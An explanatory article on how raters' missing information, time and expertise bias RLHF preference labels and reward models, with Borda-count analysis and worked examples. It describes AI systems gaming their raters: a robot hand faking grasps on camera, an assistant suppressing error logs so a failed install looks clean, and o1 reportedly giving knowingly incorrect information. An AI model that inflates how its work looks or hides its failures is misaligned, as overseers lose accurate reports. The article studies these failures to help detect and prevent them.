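# How raters' limited information, time and expertise shape preference labels and learned rewards

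## What information can be missing from a preference label?

Companies train language models partly on human judgments of their answers. Usually, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater may have chosen without seeing the document an answer summarises, without running the code in it, without the medical training to spot an error in it, or under time pressure. The label doesn't record any of these conditions, so the reward model treats every label the same way.

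OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing joint work with DeepMind, describes an early case involving a simulated robot whose task was to grasp objects. People watched its attempts on video and judged them. The robot ended up placing its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, which by OpenAI's account solved the problem. The post gives no figures for how many raters were fooled, or for how long, so it shows little more than that this can happen. But the case is unusually clear because the raters lacked a single fact, which was how far the hand was from the object along the line of sight.

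### From two outputs to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the original form of the procedure, in which three processes run side by side. In the first, an agent acts in a simulated environment, at random to begin with. In the second, the program shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person marks one as better, calls them equally good or says that they cannot be compared. In the third, a neural network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, the rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does, to collect more of that reward. The agent's new behaviour provides clips for further comparisons.

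People see very little of the behavior that a reward model scores. To teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, OpenAI needed about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model therefore extrapolated nearly all the reward that shaped the backflip from those choices. If the same information was missing from all of them, it was also missing from the extrapolated rewards.

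With language models the clips become written answers, and the policy is the language model itself. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

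Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the scores, r_A − r_B. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Because only differences matter, adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Suppose that 100 raters compare two summaries of a report without seeing the report, and 80 of them choose summary A. A reward model that fits these labels will score A about 1.39 points above B, which is the natural logarithm of the four-to-one odds. Now suppose that A reads better but contains an invented figure, and that only 30 of the same raters would have chosen it if they had been given the report. The fitted difference would then have been about −0.85. The 1.39-point lead accurately reflects what the raters prefer when they cannot see the report, and training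 will push the language model towards those preferences.

The second count in the example, the 30, stands for the full-information judgment, which is the label the same rater would give after seeing and checking everything relevant. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses a similar concept, the "deliberative reward", which is the evaluation that whoever commissions the labels wants the rater to apply after taking in all the relevant information. Both are hypothetical and are not observed in ordinary label collection, and a rater who had all the information might not always settle on one answer. Still, it is hard to say what is wrong with the 1.39 without some such concept.

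Raters often record more than which answer they prefer, but training may not use all of this information. In a ChatGPT project that Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* described in September 2026, following reporting by 404 Media, the rater first sums up in a sentence what the user wants, then compares four answers, justifies the choice in writing and scores each answer from 1 to 7. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, notes that some early language-model projects had raters use an eight-point preference scale and then reduced the result to a binary signal for the reward model. He also points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Outsiders cannot check current practice in detail because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind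 it, and the balance between human and AI-generated labels in the latest models is unknown.

### Hidden context and the rater's information state

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for any information that affects preference labels but that the reward model does not receive as input. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose makers ask its users, most of them from high-income families, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most say no because of their income, but the reward model does not receive that information. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, which seriously harms the minority who depend on it.

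The standard method assumes that each answer *a* has a utility u(a). Siththaranjan and colleagues replace this with u(a, z), where z is the hidden context and varies from one label to the next. The reward model receives only *a*, so the choice frequencies it must fit are averages over z. If 80% of users have high incomes and dislike the Pell Grant answer while the other 20% want it, the data contain an 80–20 split but no record of which group each label came from. A single score has to summarise this mixture, and the paper proves that it does so by a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks answers by how often they beat the others on average.

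Hidden context includes who the rater is, which instructions applied that day, and noise. It also includes how a rater chose, even when the choice had nothing to do with what the rater knew. For example, one contractor quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output.

The rater's information state is narrower, covering only what the rater saw, knew and had time to check when giving the label. It deserves its own name because, unlike a difference in taste, it can make a label wrong. A well-off student who would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant isn't missing any information, and studying the answer longer would not change the choice, so a developer has to decide whose preference should count. A rater who prefers the summary with the invented figure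 would choose differently after reading the report. The developer could then defer to that better-informed choice, if anyone can find out what it would be.

### Four ways a rater can fall short

Raters sometimes never see the material they need to judge an answer. ChatGPT can read web pages to answer a question, but Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that users rate the answer with a thumbs up or down without seeing those pages. An answer that misreports a page can therefore look as good to them as an accurate one. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train on these ratings. Paid raters in the ChatGPT project can also have incomplete information, because they read strangers' prompts after a filter has removed personal information. According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI has admitted that the filter can remove too much or too little. If it removes a detail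 that good advice depends on, the rater has no way to know that it is missing.

In other cases, the rater has the material but doesn't test it. A rater can read a function and like it without running it. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tries to install graphics drivers. The installation fails and the assistant suppresses the error message, so a rater who relies on the clean log prefers this attempt to one that failed with a visible error. Testing the driver would have revealed the failure.

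Expertise is harder to supply. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report of December 2024, Google told an outsourcing firm that its raters should stop skipping prompts outside their field. Earlier guidance had told raters to skip tasks for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. The new guidance reportedly asked them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise in the field. A rater without pharmacology training who follows this advice can judge whether an answer about a drug is clear and polite, but not whether the dose is correct. The note records this lack of expertise, but it could help a reward model only if someone included it in the model's input, and the reporting does not show that anyone did.

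Raters may also be rushed. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor identified as Victoria says that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that pay was withheld for work that ran over. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, drawing on the Guardian, describes a rater who felt pressed to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that such ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, a hasty rating in that programme would mislead the people who read the scores and could affect the model only through their decisions. These individual workers' accounts make it credible that raters work under such conditions, but they don't show how many labels were wrong as a result.

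Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors in 2017 averaged three to five seconds per comparison, which may be enough to judge a two-second clip of a simulated robot. Quick judgments become a problem when the decisive fact takes longer to find than the rater has. Xing argues that people then rely on features that are quick to check, such as fluency, length, format and a confident tone, and that a nearly even split between two answers may hide a large difference in quality that few raters had time to find.

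A lack of time or expertise can also leave a rater without information. A hurried rater may not open the source, and one without the relevant training may not know what to look up. The cause still matters, because providing the source document does little to help a rater who cannot understand it.

### Two meanings of "partial observability"

The technical literature uses "partial observability" for two opposite situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues use it when the rater can observe something that the learning system cannot. In their example, a rater's preferences shift with the day of the week, but the reward model has no access to the date. Lang and colleagues use it when the rater observes less than the policy does. In their model, the policy has access to the full state of the world, while the rater gets only some observations of it and judges by what they suggest about the rest. They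 describe the earlier paper as a complementary study, in which the learning algorithm lacks information rather than the human.

A single label can lack both information about the responses and information about the rater. For example, a rater might compare two programs without running either, and prefer one that crashes on an empty file. She doesn't know about the crash, and the reward model's data contains only the prompt, the two programs and her choice, not the fact that she never ran the code. The model therefore has no basis for limiting her judgment to the parts she looked at, and is trained as if she had judged the whole program. In the notation of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the hidden context z now includes whether she ran the program.

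When some raters run the code and others do not, the labels mix informed and uninformed judgments, and a statistical method might detect the conflict between them. When no one runs the code, the raters may all agree, and the reward model then fits their choices well and reproduces their uninformed judgment. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right if all the raters lacked the same information, as when the raters of the robot hand all saw it from the same angle.

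The error model in the 2017 paper shows how easy it is to overlook missing information. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, however much the two clips differ in quality. That is reasonable for lapses of attention, which average out as labels accumulate. The false grasp was a different kind of error because it occurred whenever the hand was in a certain position and always favoured the same behaviour. More labels from the same camera would have reinforced it.

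Knowing what raters checked does not necessarily reveal what they missed. A developer who records which raters ran the code can give the others' labels less weight, but if nobody ran it, the developer cannot learn from the record that it crashes. However, Lang and colleagues show that if the learning system knows how raters form beliefs from what they see, it can sometimes use their choices to work out the true value of each course of events, up to a constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however many labels are collected.

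### Looking good without intending to deceive

OpenAI wrote that its method can lead agents to adopt policies that "trick the evaluators", but an agent can learn such a policy without planning to deceive anyone. The agent starts out moving at random. Some of its movements happen to line up the manipulator with the object in the camera's view, and raters prefer these because they mistake them for grasps. The reward model learns to score such positions highly, and reinforcement learning then makes them more frequent. The policy never has to represent the camera, the rater or the rater's beliefs, as long as outputs that look good get more reward.

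A policy deceives deliberately when it has some model of the rater, predicts what she will believe, and produces an output because that belief will be false. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a policy that makes its performance look better than it is. Their definition depends on the gap between apparent and actual performance, so a policy can meet it without any intention to deceive. They distinguish this from "deceptive alignment", a scenario Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 in which a system persuades people that it shares their aims while it plans a later takeover, and from research that defines deception partly by intention. They do not rule out intention, however, and cite OpenAI's own documentation for its o1 model as showing that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information.

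It would be hard to tell from a single video whether the robot modelled what its viewer could see or whether training had only selected a hand position that looked like a grasp. Moving the camera could help distinguish the two. A policy selected under one fixed view should keep putting its hand in the old line of sight, whereas a policy that modelled its viewer should shift to the new one. This test would not be decisive, because training under many camera positions could select for a habit of tracking the camera without any notion of belief. OpenAI describes no such test, and selection is the simpler explanation of what its robot did. Selection is also consistent with the fix, since the false grasp had no advantage for training to reinforce once raters could judge depth. The same training would just as readily reinforce another flaw that raters could not see.

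## What does a reward model learn when it is not told what the rater knew?

When some raters notice a flaw in an answer, it loses some comparisons. How far its score falls depends on how the fitting procedure combines their labels with those of the raters who missed the flaw. In the idealised case that Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed, the procedure combines them by Borda count.

### Why the scores follow Borda count

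In their model, a rater in context z compares answers a and b and always picks the one with the higher utility, u(a, z) or u(b, z), with a coin flip for ties. All the variation in the labels, random slips included, therefore comes from the hidden context z, and the data record only an average over it:

p(a, b) = the share of labels that choose a over b

The Borda count of an answer is its average share against every answer in the pool, itself included:

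BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

Here n is the number of answers, and comparing an answer with itself counts as one half. By the theorem, a fitted Bradley–Terry model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

To see why, imagine adjusting the score of one answer while the others stay fixed. A higher score means that the model predicts more wins for that answer, and the fit stops improving when the predicted wins match the actual ones. At the best fit, every answer a therefore satisfies

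Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The right-hand side is n times the Borda count. The left-hand side adds up predicted wins against the same list of opponents for every answer, so it depends only on r_a and rises with it. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this short form of the proof and trace the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo.

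The equation fixes only each answer's total, so the model can get individual pairs wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains that when no set of scores reproduces the real choice frequencies, fitting selects the Bradley–Terry model closest to them in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

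The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Uniform sampling is the easiest assumption to drop. Halpern and colleagues prove a version in which the pairs can come from any distribution and the Borda count weights each opponent by how often it appears.

Assuming that each answer's score can be set freely is a bigger idealisation, because a real reward model computes every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and others for reward models that are linear in fixed features of the answers. Even if every rater prefers one answer to another, the fitted model can rank the two the wrong way round, because its few parameters also have to fit all the other comparisons. Later work extended this result to richer models. The standard objective therefore targets the Borda count ranking,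 but a real reward model may rank answers differently.

### A polished wrong answer and a plain correct one

This example and its numbers are invented. A question has three answers: A is correct and plainly written, B is polished but wrong, and C is obviously poor. Four-fifths of raters don't check the facts and like B best. The other fifth check them and judge B much worse than useless.

| Answer | Utility to raters who don't check (80%) | Utility to raters who check (20%) | Borda count | Expected utility |
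|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, plain | 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 2 |
| B: polished, wrong | 3 | −10 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| C: plainly poor | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

B beats both A and C in 80% of their comparisons, and A always beats C. B's Borda count is therefore (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.70, and A's is (0.5 + 0.2 + 1) / 3, or about 0.57. The reward model wrongly ranks B first, although A has the highest expected utility, the average of u(a, z) over raters, by a wide margin.

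Solving the equation above gives B a score about 0.70 higher than A's and 2.60 higher than C's. These scores predict that B beats A 67% of the time, B beats C 93% of the time and A beats C 87% of the time. Each prediction is off by about 13 percentage points, but the predicted total wins for each answer are correct.

Training the policy can widen the gap. Training usually penalizes the policy for drifting from the original language model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which training multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.70k), where k is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained one writes B twice as often as A at k = 1 and about 34 times as often at k = 5.

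More checking would help, but A overtakes B in Borda count only when more than one third of raters check, while one thirteenth is enough in expected utility. The thresholds differ because comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count averages an answer's rank within each context, whereas expected utility averages the utilities themselves. Raters who check put B last whether its error is worth −1 or −1,000, so a slightly wrong dose and a lethal one can produce identical labels.

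They also prove that the two orderings agree if hidden context disturbs every answer's utility independently and in the same way. Random slips of judgment may come close to meeting this condition, but missing information usually doesn't, because it matters most for answers with hidden flaws. In the example, checking changes B's utility by 13 points and A's by none.

No algorithm can always recover expected utility from such labels. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the raters value answer b at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Both populations split evenly between a and b, although b is better than a on average in the first and worse in the second.

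Numerical ratings would avoid this problem, because ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average utility if raters reported their utilities accurately. But the average is a doubtful target when raters differ in what they know. Raters who differ in taste each have some claim to be counted, whereas the 3 that a non-checking rater gives B rests on a mistake. If she shares the checkers' values, she would rate B −10 with full information. When only 5% of raters check, B's expected utility is 2.35, so B beats A on average utility too, even though every rater would reject B after checking.

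### The other answers in the pool also matter

The one-third threshold depends on C. Without C, A would need more than half the raters to check. C lowers the threshold because checkers rank even a plainly poor answer above B, so B loses some comparisons with C. If a fraction c of the sampled answers are like C, A wins once the share of checkers exceeds (1 − c) / 2. If 20% of raters check, A wins only when more than 60% of the sampled answers are plainly poor. As a language model improves and stops producing poor answers, the threshold in this example rises towards one half, even though A, B and the raters stay the same.

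Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give a sharper case in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, with two equally common types of user and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, so the one with the higher average reward now ranks lower. The reversal persists even with infinitely many labels. They prove this result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, so skipping the reward model does not avoid Borda count.

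A different voting rule would not make A win either. Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The majority labels leave out the judgments of the 20% who checked, and A wins only if more than half the raters check. The same threshold applies to Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores and looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy can beat on average. With 20% checking, a majority prefers B to each of the other answers, so this method also chooses B. When between one third and one half of raters check, Borda count does better than either method.

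### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) as a way to detect hidden context. The reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and this spread is meant to match the range of utilities across contexts. It need not shrink as labels accumulate, because it does not represent uncertainty from having too few labels.

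They tested two variants. The mean-and-variance model gives each answer a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It predicts that a beats b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices. The categorical model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent divided opinion as separate peaks, one for each group of raters.

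For a whole dataset, they compute an explained-variance measure:

r² = Var(mean scores) / (Var(mean scores) + average variance within answers)

A value near 1 means that the answers account for nearly all the variation in utility, and a low value suggests hidden context.

In the constructed example, a mean-and-variance model can match the labels almost perfectly by giving A and C narrow distributions and B a very wide one with a higher mean. Ranking the answers by mean still puts B first. A developer can instead rank them by a low quantile of each distribution, which is a score that the answer would nearly always exceed. This puts A first because B's wide spread lowers its quantile. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this approach risk-averse optimisation.

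Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When the two sets are pooled, the rater's objective becomes hidden context. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, as a reward model and used it to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the harmful answer outscored the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with human choices on the helpfulness test set.

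| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

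Both DPL models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model when responses were ranked by mean reward, so the gain came from ranking by the 0.01 quantile, not from predicting a spread alone. As intended, r² was lower on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels than on either set alone. For the mean-and-variance model it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture, and for the categorical model it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. But because 0.53 is the first model's value for mixed labels and the second model's value for harmlessness labels alone, no single cut-off separates clean data from mixed data for both models.

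The hidden context in this experiment was also partly artificial. Reward models trained on the original data could infer from the prompt which objective applied, since most of the harmlessness prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. They compared scores on fixed pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot on the result. The experiment is fair evidence that DPL can detect a strong conflict between two objectives, but it did not test differences in what raters knew.

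### What later work found

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the method on real disagreement, using the datasets MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They measured how often each reward model agreed with the raters and how well it identified the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. The second measure is the chance that the model ranks a divisive pair as more divisive than one the raters agreed on, so random guessing scores 0.5.

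The original mean-and-variance method agreed with the raters 53.3% of the time on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.3% and 68.3% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. It detected divisive pairs slightly better than chance, scoring 0.549 and 0.573, while the Bradley–Terry models scored slightly below chance. Zhang and colleagues then changed the training to use ties, to separate slight from strong preferences, and to allow for raters judging similar answers alike. Agreement rose to the Bradley–Terry level, and detection rose to 0.615 and 0.582. A classifier that predicted the full spread of raters' 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The predicted spread therefore carries a little information about real disagreement, but the better versions need richer labels than a choice between two answers.

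Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. DPL averages over z separately for each answer, so it cannot represent that the same raters who disliked one answer also disliked another. They consider this harmless when fine-tuning a language model on single answers, but serious in tasks with many steps. Their alternative learns a set of reward functions, intended to include one for each group of raters. If raters differ in what they checked, one function might match the judgments of those who checked, but a developer would still have to find out which one.

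### Uneven and uniform ignorance

When some raters check and others don't, B's error shows up in the labels as the 20% of comparisons that B loses. It is harder to tell what caused that split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot separate three sources of a split: lasting differences between raters, random variation within each rater, and raters who had no preference but had to pick something.

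Suppose that one rater in five always checks and the others never do, or that every rater checks one time in five. Both cases produce the same 80–20 split between B and A, and in both, two different raters disagree 32% of the time. Asking the same rater twice distinguishes the cases, because she never contradicts herself in the first but does so 32% of the time in the second, provided she doesn't remember her earlier choice. Saravanan and colleagues prove this in general but confirm it only on synthetic data. Letting raters abstain reveals the missing preferences, though a rater who finds B convincing has no reason to abstain.

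Even lasting disagreement among raters doesn't show who is right. An informed minority and a minority with unusual tastes can produce the same labels, and risk-averse ranking treats them alike because it lowers the score of any answer that divides raters. That worked for jailbreaks because the divisive answers were the harmful ones, but the same rule would penalise a correct answer that looks wrong until someone checks it.

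In the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, most disagreement had little to do with knowledge. Raters differed over length in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they classified and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. A wide predicted spread is therefore more likely to reflect a disagreement about length than a mistake that only some raters caught. These percentages do not measure how common errors are, because a mistake that every rater missed produces no disagreement.

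If the share of checkers in the example falls to zero, B wins every comparison, and its Borda count rises to 0.83, against 0.50 for A and 0.17 for C. Nothing in these labels would lead a DPL model to give B a wide spread, so risk-averse ranking also puts B first. In the framework of Saravanan and colleagues, the measure of lasting disagreement is exactly zero when the choice is unanimous. The labels would be the same if B were correct and every rater had verified it, so no calculation on the labels alone can distinguish the two situations, however many raters the developer hires.

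The problem arises even when a few raters catch the error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which would by itself put about 5% of labels on the worse option, even when the difference is obvious. If 3% of raters check and reject B, their labels look like ordinary slips. Raters who cannot check will still disagree about tone and length, so a dataset can contain a lot of disagreement without any of it being about the error. To find the error, a developer needs something besides the labels, such as a test that runs the code, or an account of what raters could see and what they would infer about the rest.

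## What gets rewarded when the rater sees only part of the work?

If no rater notices an error, the labels don't reflect it. A developer may still know why the raters missed it, for instance that they read only the agent's log. Lang and colleagues built a model of RLHF around this kind of knowledge, in which the rater sees less than the policy does. The model has a single rater with fixed values, so it leaves out the disagreements between raters that lead to Borda count. The results are mathematical, with a few small experiments on simulated raters.

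### How the rater's guesses enter the reward

A course of events, s, is the whole sequence of states that the agent's work passes through. Its return, G(s), adds up the rewards of those states and stands for what the work is really worth to the rater. She never sees s itself. She sees only an observation O(s), such as a log or a camera view, which may be the same for several courses of events. After seeing an observation o, she gives each course of events s a probability B(s | o), her belief that s is what happened. She then values the observation at its expected return:

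V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

Given two observations, she picks o over o′ with probability σ(V(o) − V(o′)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to her estimates of the returns. (The paper also includes a constant for how consistently she picks the better-looking option. It doesn't affect the argument, so the formulas here leave it out.)

Standard RLHF makes no allowance for the observation or the belief. It assumes that she compared the true courses of events and chose with probability σ(G(s) − G(s′)). With unlimited comparisons, the return that fits her choices is therefore not G but

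G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

plus a constant that makes no difference to training. The developer wants to maximise J, the average of G over what the policy does. Training instead maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a real grasp by the robot hand is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. A rater who sees the hand over the object thinks a grasp is 90% likely, so a real grasp and a false one both get an inferred return of 0.9. The robot drops the object in 30% of its real attempts, where the rater can see it. Trying to grasp therefore earns 0.63 on average (0.7 × 0.9), while the false grasp always earns 0.9. Training favours the false grasp, although its true return is 0 and real attempts average 0.7.

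### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes about a course of events with two quantities:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimation error

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimation error

In the robot example, the rater overestimates a false grasp by 0.9 and underestimates a real one by 0.1. Averaging each kind of error over everything a policy does gives the policy's overestimation error, Ē⁺, and its underestimation error, Ē⁻.

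When answers are either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0) and the rater is always certain of her verdict, Ē⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. It equals the share of answers that are wrong multiplied by the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. Ē⁺ can therefore fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, even if its mistakes are as convincing as before.

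Both of the paper's failure modes compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The policy gains approval while the rater overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: Ē⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J. The rater underestimates the policy less, but the work is worth less.

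Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, since having better-informed raters sounds like a good thing. The paper compares it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the hour for planning. A student who spends the whole hour on the report leaves the advisor better informed but gets less out of the meeting.

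The paper's central theorem concerns a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Compared with any policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any course of events at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy, this becomes

Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J

The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side can be larger only if Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J meets the definition of overjustification.

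The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it sets no minimum size for either effect. It does establish that these are the only two ways a policy can gain approval while losing real value. Lang and colleagues argue that the same holds for direct preference optimisation.

However, a misleading appearance is not harmful in itself. In one of the paper's cases, the rater overestimates an action that really is the best available. In another, the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so the rater marks both down and training settles on a mediocre action, which is itself better than it looks. The agent may also hide something it did not cause. In another example, it has no control over how an episode begins, but training can reward it for concealing a bad start or for giving up value to reveal a good one.

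### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's main worked example is the software assistant that can suppress error messages. It first installs graphics drivers, which always works and is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics processors. The attempt succeeds with probability p. Success is worth 10, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r is how much the rater minds the concealment itself.

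A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the assistant hid a failed installation or stopped after the drivers, the log shows only that the drivers work. When the rater sees such a log, she assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure and 1 − p_H to the assistant having stopped. She therefore values the log at 1 − p_H(5 + r).

With p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these averages:

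| Action after installing the drivers | True return (J) | Apparent return (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the attempt with errors suppressed. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates that attempt by 1.5 on average but would have judged the normal attempt correctly.

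The two ways of trying CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure brings the total to −4, so hiding pays if the quiet log looks better than that, which happens when

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

When r = 1, training stops rewarding concealment only if the rater is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. This threshold falls as she minds concealment more, to one half at r = 5 and one fifth at r = 20.

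Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. When p is below 1/3, CUDA isn't worth attempting and the assistant should stop after the drivers. Take p = 0.1, r = 1 and a very suspicious rater with p_H = 0.9. Stopping is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to her, because she assumes that something went wrong. Trying CUDA with a normal log is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. Because the normal log leaves no room for suspicion, training selects an installation that will probably fail, which is a case of overjustification. A trusting rater wouldn't help either, because when p_H is below the threshold the assistant goes back to hiding errors. No value of p_H makes stopping look best as long as CUDA has any chance of working, because an attempt with errors suppressed ends either in the same quiet log as stopping or in a visible success, and so always looks better.

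### Paying to show a success

In the companion example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. With default settings, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python. A verbose setting records the success, but it produces a long log that the rater would rather not read, which subtracts r from the value of the outcome. Relative to installing Python alone, installing NumPy adds 5 and a visible failure subtracts 1.

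When the log shows only Python, the rater gives probability p_D to a silent NumPy success. Stopping then looks worth 5p_D more than Python alone. A verbose attempt looks worth p(5 − r) − (1 − p), which is what it really is worth. Verbose logging therefore wins when

p_D < (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, this threshold is 0.3. A rater below it is too suspicious, so the assistant produces a long log to prove what it did, while a rater above it is too trusting, so the assistant skips NumPy and still gets credit. The right choice is a default installation, which is worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for a verbose one and 0 for stopping. But training never selects it, whatever the rater believes, because a default installation can at best produce the same quiet log as stopping, and it risks a visible failure.

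When the assistant skips NumPy under a trusting rater, the paper counts its behaviour as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The behaviour meets the technical definition of overjustification, but the name fits less well, because the assistant has explained nothing to the rater and has only dropped a policy that she slightly underestimated. Overjustification therefore doesn't always mean that a policy provides too much information.

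Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training reward functions on simulated choices with p fixed at 0.5. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four settings, where the assistant used verbose logging instead of skipping the installation as predicted.

### What the argument assumes about the rater

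Lang and colleagues assume that raters compute expected returns over every possible history. They acknowledge that real people do not do this, but they consider the assumption generous to the rater, and they show that in some situations no way of choosing would produce a good result. The robot hand can illustrate their argument. An honest attempt sometimes ends in a visible drop and otherwise looks like a grasp, while a false grasp always looks like a grasp. If that view scores higher than a drop, faking the grasp scores better on average than attempting it, and if it scores lower, dropping the object on purpose does. An honest attempt never scores best, because the inferred reward depends only on the view. The white lines that OpenAI added worked by changing what the raters could see.

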